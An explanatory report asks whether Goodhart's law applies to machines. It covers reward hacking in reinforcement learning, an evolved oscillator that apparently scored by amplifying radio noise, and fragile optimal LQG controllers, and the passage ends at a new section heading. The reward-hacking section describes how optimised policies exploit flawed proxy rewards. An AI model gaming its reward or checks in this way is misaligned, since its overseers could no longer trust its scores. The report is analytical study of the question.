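# Goodhart's law outside social systems: evidence from robotics and control

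## Whether proxy failure needs people who game the measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. The law comes from economics, and most familiar examples involve people, such as teachers who teach to the test or officials who manipulate their target figures. Engineers also optimise measures when they tune a controller to do well on a formula, let a computer search through thousands of circuit designs, or train a robot to raise a score supplied by a camera or simulator. A circuit cannot deliberately game its score, and researchers disagree about whether measures can fail in such systems the way they fail in an economy.

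The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, measured independently of the training signal. The proxy is the signal they optimise instead. Proxy failure occurs when optimisation raises the proxy while the true objective falls. It also occurs when optimisation raises both the proxy and an unwanted outcome that training on the true objective would not have produced. A robot that grasps badly because its training stopped early is not an example of proxy failure. Optimisation pressure is how far a search or training process has moved the system towards higher proxy scores.

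### Goodhart's statement about monetary policy

Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to use it for control. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he later called it a throwaway line in a speech. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

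The regularity in question linked the money supply to economic activity and prices. As Davies explains in *goodhart as epistemologist*, this relation had seemed fairly stable. It broke down when the authorities made the money supply a target, hoping to influence activity and prices through it.

An economy responds to its own indicators because they summarise people's decisions, and a new policy gives people new reasons to decide differently. Suppose the authorities restrict one kind of bank deposit. Banks then gain by offering a substitute that the official figure leaves out, and customers who still want credit accept it. The measured quantity of money falls while spending continues much as before, even if no one intends any deception. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, that people revise their expectations when policy changes, so a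 relation estimated under the old policy is a poor guide to the effects of a new one. Regulators respond too. *goodharts law* (2018), a blog post that reproduces what appear to be Goodhart's own recollections, describes authorities who want to show they have met their target and may therefore overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

### The narrow view and the general view

On the narrow view, Goodhart's law is mainly about how people respond to a measure, and little of it remains without them. Radix UK calls it "really a statement about how people behave". A bank changes its conduct because its managers understand the rule, whereas a motor's speed depends on its voltage and load, whether or not an engineer records it. Davies's example of a thermostat also fits this view. The thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a perfectly good measure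 of what the thermostat is there to control.

Engineers can also stop the machine, look at what it did, change the score and run the training again, whereas a central bank has a single economy and waits months or years for its figures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), who worry about proxy failures, still write in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that these have so far usually been avoidable in practice, given some care. Many of the best-known machine examples come from video games and simple physics simulators. A defender of the narrow view can call those programming errors that a search happened to find and a programmer can correct, and can fairly ask for an example in a serious machine that persisted after a competent engineer tried to fix it.

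On the general view, selecting by an imperfect measure can cause proxy failure even if nobody games the measure. Such a measure agrees with the true objective in some cases and departs from it in others, so a process that keeps the highest scorers will keep good candidates as well as candidates whose scores exceed their worth. The overrated candidates can matter more as selection gets stronger. This reasoning applies whether a bank invented a candidate after reading the regulations or a random mutation in a computer program produced it. Skalse and colleagues open with examples of both kinds: universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look selective, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

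The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Arithmetic can settle whether a measure can fail without people, but not how often measures fail in real machines or whether the failures persist after the first round of repairs. The narrow view is most persuasive on those last two points.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The usual classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G(s) for the true worth of a system's state s and M(s) for its score on the metric. A "regulator", whoever does the optimising, cannot see G and so accepts only states for which M(s) reaches a threshold c. Raising c is a simple form of optimisation pressure. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between G and M collapse, and they distinguish four variants.

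Regressional failure needs nothing more than noise. The model is

M = G + noise,

and a high score then reflects some mixture of merit and luck. An engineer who tries a thousand walking gaits once each on a robot, and keeps the one that the speed sensor rated fastest, has partly selected for a lucky run. If merit and noise follow normal distributions of equal spread, a gait that scores 4 units above average is on average worth only 2 units above it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable wherever the metric is inexact.

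The effect is also milder than it first appears. In the example just given, a higher score still predicts a better gait, so harder selection still improves the expected gait, even though the winners fall short of their scores. Harder selection can make the winners worse if extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit. The very highest scores then come mostly from errors, and the expected merit of the winners falls back towards that of a gait picked at random. Whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful therefore depends on the tails of the distributions, the rare cases far from the average.

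Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between score and worth no longer holds. An engineer might fit a straight line to a wing's lift at small angles and then search for the angle with the greatest lift; the line keeps rising, and the search settles on an angle at which the real wing stalls. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The model may have been too simple all along, with an error too small to notice in the range where the data lay. Or the system itself may behave differently beyond some boundary, which they write as

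G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Their own illustration is an instrument for measuring wind that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If someone plans a wind farm from an accurate map of wind speeds and builds enough windmills, the windmills slow the wind and the map is no longer correct. The intervention may act on a common cause of the proxy and the goal, on an intermediate step between them, or directly on the proxy. An installer who puts the heater beside the thermostat, for example, warms the sensor while the room stays cold. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure does not require any mistake about conditions before the intervention.

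Adversarial failure does involve someone else. For example, a carmaker that knows the emissions test can program its engines to run cleanly only during the test. Manheim and Garrabrant also count agents who exploit a metric for private ends, as well as the "cobra effect", named after a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. They treat the story as doubtful history.

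Of the four variants, only the adversarial one needs a second actor. Manheim and Garrabrant define the regressional, extremal and causal variants with a single regulator and a system that has no aims. They add that adversaries do damage through the same mechanisms. The carmaker manipulates the metric directly, and a bank with a new kind of deposit adds a cause that the regulator had not accounted for. People who game a measure can therefore cause a failure that can also arise without them. They may well cause it fastest, since a person can deliberately look for the gap between measure and goal.

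### Selection and control

A separate doubt concerns machines that regulate something without searching for anything. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides what people call optimisation into two clusters. In selection, a process builds a candidate, receives a score for it, and tries again. The standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and applies a steadily stricter standard for keeping them. Bad candidates only waste computing time, earlier trials do not alter the quality of later ones, and only the final output matters. In control, a device acts in the world and cannot go back and try again. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by what its sensors detect, and every correction changes which corrections remain possible.

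The four variants of Goodhart's law do not apply equally to selection and control. Regressional and extremal failure arise naturally wherever a process compares many candidates by score. Causal failure is the more serious danger for a controller, which changes the surroundings its sensors measure and often cannot restore them. In the online discussion of these ideas, a commenter suggested that Goodhart's law properly applies only to selection, with the causal variant as a possible exception. The commenter reasoned that a selection process has an explicit score, which an observer can compare with what the designers wanted, while a simple controller may have no such score, so that its "goal" is only an observer's reading of its behaviour. The commenter made an exception for reinforcement learning, where the feedback is explicit, described the whole suggestion as weakly held, and soon backed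 away from denying that the variants apply to controllers.

It does, however, explain why the thermostat supports the narrow view less than it seems to. A thermostat does not search, and it corrects the quantity its owner cares about. Most modern robot controllers differ on both counts. Demski notes that engineers very often design effective controllers by search, for instance by training a neural network on data from a physics simulator until it can steer a robot. The search then runs on a proxy, and any errors in the proxy carry over into the controller and show up when the robot moves. Some controllers also search while they operate. A chess program examines many possible moves before each move, and a robot that plans ahead in a model of its surroundings does something similar.

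### Reinforcement learning and hackable rewards

Reinforcement learning is the commonest form of such search in robotics. The rule that turns a robot's observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. After each action the robot's situation changes, and a formula called the reward function issues a number, the reward. The sum of these numbers over a stretch of behaviour is the return,

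r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the return it earns on average. Training consists of trying the policy out and adjusting the network so that J rises. The word "reward" suggests something the robot enjoys, but it is only the number that the training procedure pushes upwards. Reward hacking is the name for proxy failure in reinforcement learning, where the proxy is the reward.

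Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, together with a set of policies the robot might adopt. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy value but lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, so raising the proxy value can never lower the true value.

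Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. Small changes in what the owner values can make a safe proxy hackable. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally is safe if the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

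Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are almost never available when policies may act partly at random. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Under each reward function, value therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction across the space of these frequencies. Unless two reward functions share exactly the same direction, some small change in policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. So an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all as equal, in which case the robot can learn nothing from it. Useful exceptions exist when the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, as in the house with three rooms.

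Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy does not require an agent that knows about the measure, so to that extent it supports the view that proxy failure doesn't need people who game it. But the definition shows only that failure is possible, and in a rather weak sense, because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near either of them. It also counts cases where the proxy score falls while the true outcome improves, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change while scoring badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

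Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the cobra effect helps to show why reward hacking by a learning robot is different. In the formula, the agent's goal after the incentive is the sum of its original goal and the regulator's metric. A network that starts from random weights has no original goal, so only the metric is left, and a failure that comes from pursuing the metric alone is extremal or causal. A defender of the narrow view might still treat the two as the same, because the robot, like the snake breeders, is an agent under an incentive. That argument has more force when a person scores the robot's behaviour, or when a second network learns to do so, because the training can then exploit the weaknesses of another party.

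### What to ask of each case

Evidence on the dispute ranges from physical circuits in a laboratory to figures simulated in software. The same four questions apply to every case.

- Did anyone measure the true objective separately from the proxy? A high score together with odd-looking behaviour is an anecdote until someone shows that the thing the designers wanted became worse.
- Was there a ground-truth control, that is, a comparison run with the same optimiser and the same budget, trained on the true objective? Without one, a poor result may only mean that the task was hard or the optimiser weak.
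- Was a person or another learner in the loop? A human judge can be fooled without gaming anything, but a case that depends on human judgement is poor evidence about systems that contain no people.
- Was the system physical or simulated? A failure in a simulator may come from an error in its code, and a defender of the narrow view can put it down to careless programming. That answer is not available when the failure occurs in hardware, where the physics is whatever it is.

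## An evolved circuit that amplified radio noise

The evolved circuit that Skalse and colleagues cite came from an experiment at the University of Sussex. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Half of the runs succeeded. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, apparently because they amplified radio waves from computers in the same laboratory.

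### Evolution on physical hardware

Bird and Layzell designed the circuits with an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), which they wrote with colleagues, explains the method. A computer program writes each candidate design as a string of numbers and usually begins with a population of random strings. A formula called the fitness function scores each candidate. The program then copies higher-scoring strings more often, changes some numbers at random and swaps stretches of numbers between pairs of strings. The results form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. The fitness function is the proxy, and each generation adds optimisation pressure.

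Engineers who evolve robot controllers usually score them in a simulator, which is often quicker and can run unattended. Bird and Layzell instead tested every candidate as a real circuit. A simulator includes only the effects its programmer thought relevant, whereas a real circuit responds to heat, stray radio waves and disturbances in the mains supply.

The circuits ran on a board that Layzell had built for such experiments. Layzell (1998) explained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that researchers could not choose the basic components of commercial reconfigurable chips, and that test equipment could reach only a small part of each chip. His board was a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components. A computer could open and close the switches to wire the components together in any combination in less than a thousandth of a second. The switches were semiconductor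 devices with a little resistance and capacitance, so they could affect how a circuit behaved.

Layzell's oscillator experiment used ten transistors and no capacitors. A conventional oscillator sets its timing by discharging a capacitor through a resistor, and slower oscillations need larger component values. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually connect them externally, which costs more. Layzell wanted a precise oscillation of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second) without them. An earlier evolved circuit had apparently used the stray capacitances in its chip for timing, and he hoped the search would find something similar.

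### How the fitness function worked

After the computer had wired up a candidate, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The whole measurement therefore covered 2 milliseconds. This was the evaluation window, the length of behaviour that goes into one score. The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) when f > 60 Hz,

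fitness = a when f ≤ 60 Hz.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The function thus rewarded a strong output, a constant frequency and a frequency close to 25 kHz. A signal that stayed at exactly 25 kHz scored the maximum for frequency. A steady 20 kHz signal scored 80 per cent of that maximum, and one that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 kHz scored two thirds.

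The term a stood on its own because ten transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments, Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillations, which gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward any output, even noise, to get evolution started.

### How a radio signal could pass as an oscillation

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, with frequencies within 1 per cent of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. When they measured some other high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, they saw signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly.

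The fitness function suggests how such circuits evolved. Before any candidate oscillated, the program chose which strings to copy by amplitude alone, which favoured amplifiers. In some circuits, the amplifier's input was a metal track on the board that ended at an open switch. The track could serve as an aerial, and the open switch had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so the faint charge that radio waves induced did not drain away. Once the amplified signal exceeded 10 millivolts, the frequency meter responded to it exactly as it would to an oscillation the circuit had generated.

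At 25 kHz, 2 milliseconds is only 50 cycles. A radio signal that stayed nearly constant for that long gave a ratio f_min / f_max close to 1, and if its frequency was anywhere near the target, it also earned most of the remaining reward. Drift after the twentieth reading did not reduce the reward.

Bird and Layzell write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified signals from nearby computers. They confirmed the very high input resistance. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed. Bird and Layzell observed the unstable output of the high-scoring circuits directly, but its origin in the computers is a plausible inference, because they do not report switching the computers off to see whether the signal disappeared.

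Some retellings are less careful. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" by passing a computer's hum straight into the oscilloscope. According to the paper, more than one circuit did this, and a different instrument had supplied the scores before the oscilloscope revealed the problem. Dharna, Lu and colleagues note in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that such stories in evolutionary computation mostly circulated informally until researchers collected them in 2020, so there is good reason to rely on the original paper.

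### Whether this was proxy failure

The oscilloscope let Bird and Layzell measure the true objective independently of the score, but they used it to inspect finished circuits and do not show how stability changed from one generation to the next. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the true objective probably stayed low rather than falling as the score and the amplification of stray signals grew. This matches the part of the definition about unwanted outcomes, provided that training on the true objective would not have produced the same amplifiers.

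Only a ground-truth control could establish that, and the experiment had none, though two of its results help a little. The ten successful runs show that the task was possible with these components and this search method, so the amplifiers were not the best the board could produce. The preliminary runs, which rewarded oscillation itself, came closest to training on the true objective, but the search failed to get started. The flawed proxy produced the ten good oscillators as well as the amplifiers, so Layzell would have been worse off without it.

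The evidence that nobody gamed the measure is much stronger. Instruments and a formula computed every score automatically. The computers emitted the same radio waves whatever the circuits did, and no person or second learner adjusted to the fitness function. The circuits were also physical, so a simulator bug cannot explain the result. The case is hard to dispute as a demonstration that a measure can fail without people responding to it. But it gives little evidence of how often this happens, since Bird and Layzell worked in one laboratory and do not report how many of their circuits behaved like radios.

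### Thompson's tone discriminator

Another Sussex experiment, from the mid-1990s, shows that a search can use unexpected physics and still produce what its designer wanted. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure, and limited the search to a 10 by 10 block of cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components, and many people thought the task impossible.

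The program kept a population of 50 circuits, each specified by 1,800 bits, and ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its fitness depended on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched between 5 volts and 0 volts with no visible errors on the oscilloscope, which Thompson had left connected throughout.

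He then worked out which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether the circuit performed worse. Only 32 were needed. Some of these had no connection that could have influenced the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. No ordinary digital design would rely on either effect, but the circuit performed its task, so there was no proxy failure. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes another evolved tone discriminator, on a more recent chip.

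Thompson's test was also harder to pass using a signal from outside the circuit. It lasted 5 seconds per circuit, 2,500 times as long as Layzell's, and the correct output depended on tones that arrived in an unpredictable order. A radio signal from a nearby computer, even if steady, would not change in step with those tones.

His circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced during evolution, but began to make errors outside it. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Some of Bird and Layzell's true oscillators were even more fragile and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Jason Lohn of NASA told Salon that in experiments with a faulty power wire, repairing the wire ruined many of the most promising circuits.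 Such fragility counts against the proxy only if the true objective requires a circuit to work beyond one chip in one room, and a fitness function that tests circuits in only one room cannot show whether they do.

### Whether a better fitness function would have been enough

One objection is that Layzell wrote a poor fitness function, which rewarded noise by design and covered only 2 milliseconds of behaviour. Every successful oscillator reached 100 millivolts, so a cut-off at that level would have excluded the 10 to 50 millivolt signals. Using a cut-off from the first generation might have prevented the search from starting, since Thompson's early attempts failed when his measure registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold. But Layzell could have added the cut-off later in the run, or sampled the best circuits for longer.

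Thompson's experiment is a good example of such a repair. Because of small errors in his measuring circuit, candidates that copied their input to their output earned some fitness, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted two constants so that these useless circuits scored zero, and the search went on to solve the task. On the narrow view of Goodhart's law, we would expect this result when an engineer can inspect a machine and run the training again.

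Layzell had taken two precautions against false readings. He set the 60 Hz limit so that 50 Hz hum from the British mains would not count as an oscillation, and he chose a frequency meter that prevented aliasing, in which a fast signal sampled at intervals appears to be a slower one. *Evolving oscillators in silico (1999)* reports circuits that satisfied their fitness goal by aliasing a multiple of the target frequency. Neither precaution excluded the radio signals. In still earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the attached oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it. Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained search on hardware may exploit any physical property that affects a circuit, including properties of the surrounding room. A designer could not have listed all of these properties in advance.

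A designer may not need the list, though. Testing each finalist for longer, or in another room, would expose many borrowed signals without anyone guessing where they came from. Thompson proposed a similar approach for fragile circuits, scoring every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. He added that this might not work, because no test could cover every combination of conditions. The radio is therefore evidence that designers will overlook particular loopholes, but not that repairs fail. Bird and Layzell do not report rerunning the search with a corrected fitness function, so nobody knows whether another unintended signal would have taken the radio's place.

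A later experiment shows that a longer window is not always enough. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and scored it by counting its pulses for a full second, 500 times as long as Layzell's window. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but an oscilloscope showed that its pulses were irregular, and in repeated measurements its frequency missed the target by up to 100 Hz. Counting pulses does not measure their spacing, so uneven pulses can score as well as even ones. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may still have been too short, but they also consider the density of the chip and the steepness of their fitness function as possible causes. They had not yet tested any of the three.

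## Optimal controllers that lose their stability margin

A rough fitness function could explain Layzell's radio circuits, but it can't explain a well-known result in control theory, where engineers define the objective function exactly and solve for the controller that minimises it, without any search or training. In 1978 John Doyle, in work for Honeywell, showed that such a controller can become unstable when the real machine differs very slightly from the model.

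### How an LQG controller works

A feedback controller reads a sensor and uses the reading to set an input to a machine, such as a car's throttle or a motor's voltage. Engineers call the machine the plant. The loop of plant and controller is stable if deviations die away after a disturbance, and unstable if they grow.

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method uses a linear model of the plant with normally distributed random disturbances and sensor noise. The designer chooses a quantity to minimise, usually a weighted sum of the average squared deviations and the average squared control effort. The controller that minimises the expected value of this quantity has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's current state by combining the model's predictions with the sensor readings. A regulator then multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to obtain the input. The designer can solve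 for each part separately, and the combination is optimal if the model is correct.

A plant's gain is how strongly it responds to an input. Let m be the true gain divided by the modelled gain, so m = 1 means a perfect model. The gain margin is the range of m over which the loop stays stable. Real gains drift, for instance when a motor warms up or a battery runs down, so a controller with a very narrow margin is dangerous.

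### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has only two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

The prime marks a rate of change, u is the control input and y is the sensor reading. The disturbance w has intensity s, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The input acts directly only on x₂, while the sensor reads only x₁. The cost is the long-run average of

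q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

For the model, where m = 1, the optimal regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted sensor readings, with d = 2 + √(4 + s). A heavier weight on deviations therefore makes the regulator act more strongly, and larger assumed disturbances make the estimator give the sensor reading more weight.

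Now suppose that the real gain is m but the estimator still uses 1. Deviations in the loop behave as combinations of terms e^(λt), where λ is a root of

λ⁴ + (d + f − 4)λ³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)λ² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]λ + [1 + (1 − m)df] = 0.

The loop is stable only if all four coefficients after the first are positive. Since m appears in just the last two, this gives

m < 1 + 1/(df) and m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

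For f = d = 4, the limiting case as q and s approach zero, these conditions allow m between 0.875 and 1.0625. For f = d = 10, they allow m between 0.92 and 1.01. These necessary conditions were enough for Doyle's proof. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the roots of a polynomial, gives the same upper limits but raises the lower ones to about 0.924 and 0.930. The last column of the table gives the margin the same regulator would have if it measured both state variables exactly, without an estimator.

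| f and d | q and s | Stable range of m, LQG | Stable range of m, both states known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | near 0 | 0.924 to 1.0625 | above 0.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.930 to 1.01 | above 0.2 |
| 100 | 9,600 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

An actual gain 2 per cent above the model's leaves the loop stable in the first row but destabilises it in the second. The extra response appears as a difference between the sensor reading and the estimator's prediction. The estimator multiplies this difference by d and the regulator multiplies the resulting estimate by f, so the gain error is multiplied by df in the stability conditions. When both states are known, heavier weights make the loop more tolerant of gain error.

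Doyle's loop cannot tolerate a gain increase of more than 6.25 per cent, whatever the values of q and s, and large values reduce the tolerance almost to nothing. Doyle asked what margins LQG controllers are guaranteed to have, and the entire abstract of his paper, as quoted in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026), is "There are none". *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reworks the example for a discrete-time controller, with q and s equal to 1,000. That loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by more than 0.07 per cent or falls by about 2 per cent. Margins can be just as poor when the plant is stable on its own.

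### The case for calling it proxy failure

Engineers who write about Doyle's example call the problem fragility or poor robustness. Classing it under Goodhart's law is this report's interpretation. The nearest precedent is a mailing-list exchange, *"optimal control" theory question* (Baker and Meeker, 2018). Baker described a half-remembered result, different from Doyle's, in which an optimal controller moves uncertainty into quantities that are hard to observe, and Meeker replied that it sounded like "Goodhart's Curse". That was a passing remark about an anecdote, so the classification has to rest on the definition of proxy failure.

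The proxy is the expected cost on the model, and the true objective is low cost on the real plant, which requires stability. If the real gain is 1.02, an LQG controller designed for that gain stabilises the plant, but with f = d = 10, the controller that is optimal for a gain of 1 does not. A stabilising controller therefore exists, and the instability comes from optimising for the wrong plant. The failure involves no person, second learner or programming error.

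A controller with a worse score can be much safer. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, sets the plant's input from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Tuned by an ordinary rule of thumb, it keeps Doyle's plant stable at any gain above about a third of the modelled one. It must score worse than the LQG controller on the modelled cost, because the LQG controller minimizes that cost.

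But the table is weaker evidence about optimisation pressure than it looks. Raising q and s changes the cost and the assumed noise, so it does not optimise a fixed proxy harder. Each row shows the exact optimum for a different problem. To find out whether optimisation itself reduces the margin, an engineer has to hold the cost fixed and compare controllers that minimise it to different degrees.

MacMillan and McCuller's calculations for LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, allow roughly that comparison. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 controllers, which keep its mirrors and other parts in position but also add noise to the measurements. MacMillan and McCuller redesigned one that corrects a sideways rotation of the mirrors. Their cost function combined the total motion of the mirrors with the loss of detection range. Detection range is the distance at which the detector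 can pick up merging neutron stars, and the controller's noise shortens it. They varied the relative weight of the two terms and calculated an LQG controller for each weighting.

Every LQG controller that beat LIGO's hand-tuned one on both terms of the cost had a poor phase margin, which is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. MacMillan and McCuller report phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. They then limited how strongly the loop could amplify a signal at any frequency, and minimised the same cost within that limit. The looser the limit, the lower the modelled noise and the smaller the phase margin. This trade-off is the best evidence that over-optimisation is involved, although it comes from a model fitted to measured noise, not from running the new controllers on the detector.

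### The case for calling it model error

A control engineer can fairly object that the measure was sound. The cost is right for the plant in the model, and the controller minimises it. The mistake is in the value of m, an ordinary measurement error. On this view, Doyle's example is no more a case of Goodhart's law than a bridge that collapses because someone recorded the wrong strength for its steel. A narrow margin is also only a risk, since the LQG controller performs as designed if the real gain stays within it.

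A long training run can produce robot policies that exploit errors in a trained simulator, but LQG design involves no trial and error and does not search for errors in the model. Doyle's controller gains nothing from the difference between 1 and 1.02. It is fragile because the cost function does not reward tolerance of such a difference, so the optimization reduces tolerance wherever that lowers the cost even slightly.

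The objection defeats the strong claim that optimisation finds and exploits a flaw, but not the weaker claim that it makes a design more sensitive to error. A wrong value for the strength of steel would endanger a carelessly designed bridge as much as an optimised one, whereas in Doyle's example a 2 per cent gain error causes instability with some optimal controllers and is harmless with the PID controller. The case best fits the extremal variant of the four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, because the gain error matters only once optimisation has narrowed the margin. It is reasonable to count the case as proxy failure if the real plant lies outside the margin, and only as a loss of safety if it does not.

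### Guaranteed margins and robust control

Before Doyle's paper, control engineers had a robustness guarantee for a special case. If sensors measure every state variable exactly, the method needs no estimator and reduces to the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) gives the classical result that, in continuous time, such controllers remain stable at any gain above half the modelled one, and with up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* lists conditions for the guarantee, including positive weights and no cost terms that multiply a state by an input. In plants with several inputs, a tiny error in one input can still destabilise the loop if the cost couples the inputs to one another.

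Few machines have a perfect sensor for every state variable, so Doyle proposed a repair for the estimator. The designer bases it on a deliberately false noise model, which makes the estimates less accurate but improves the stability margin. For Doyle's plant, suppose the designer keeps q = 1 but assumes disturbances of intensity one million that enter only through the same channel as the control input. The loop then tolerates gains from about 0.52 to 6 times the modelled value, but the controller is no longer optimal for the original noise.

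Robust control, which developed from the late 1970s, makes tolerance part of the problem. The designer specifies a set of plants, for example all those with a gain between 0.8 and 1.2, and looks for a controller that works on every one of them. One common tool is the H-infinity norm, which measures the largest amplification at any frequency, whereas the LQG cost averages over frequencies. If G is the combined response of plant and controller, MacMillan and McCuller's limit has the form

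|G/(1 − G)| ≤ γ.

This limit keeps the phase margin above roughly 1/γ radians, so γ = 1.27 gives about 45 degrees. It also guarantees stability for plants whose response differs from the model by a relative error below 1/γ at every frequency, provided that the error does not change the number of unstable modes. In the paper's calculations, some controllers with this limit kept much of the noise reduction while matching the phase margin of LIGO's hand-tuned design. They improved on that design in both terms of the cost function, cutting the loss of detection range by about a factor of ten and the mirror motion by up to a factor of four.

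Another option is to measure the plant more accurately, but this can require a great deal of data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant whose input gain is unknown. They proved that, given enough recorded runs N, any method that turns the recordings into a linear controller has an average excess cost of at least

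H / (4 × I × N)

on some plant close to the nominal one. Here H measures how sensitive the cost is to an error in the gain, and I is the information about the gain in one run. They let a single number σ set both the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. As σ shrinks, H grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2), while I settles at a constant if a fixed controller collects the data without extra test signals. Cutting σ by a factor of 100 therefore requires about 1,000 times as many runs to keep the bound at the same level. Lee and colleagues also note that certain plants lack robustness under any controller, in which case the engineer may have to change the machine or its sensors.

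The history partly supports the narrow view of Goodhart's law, because engineers understood the failure and found repairs that work. But the repairs depend on someone choosing the right set of plants, and a robust controller has no guarantee outside that set. MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) tells students to use the time saved by automatic design to check whether the controller would work as well on the real system as it does in software. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, is more pessimistic about formal methods. He notes that robust control brings its own computational and conceptual burdens, and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

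## Hand-written rewards and flawed physics simulators

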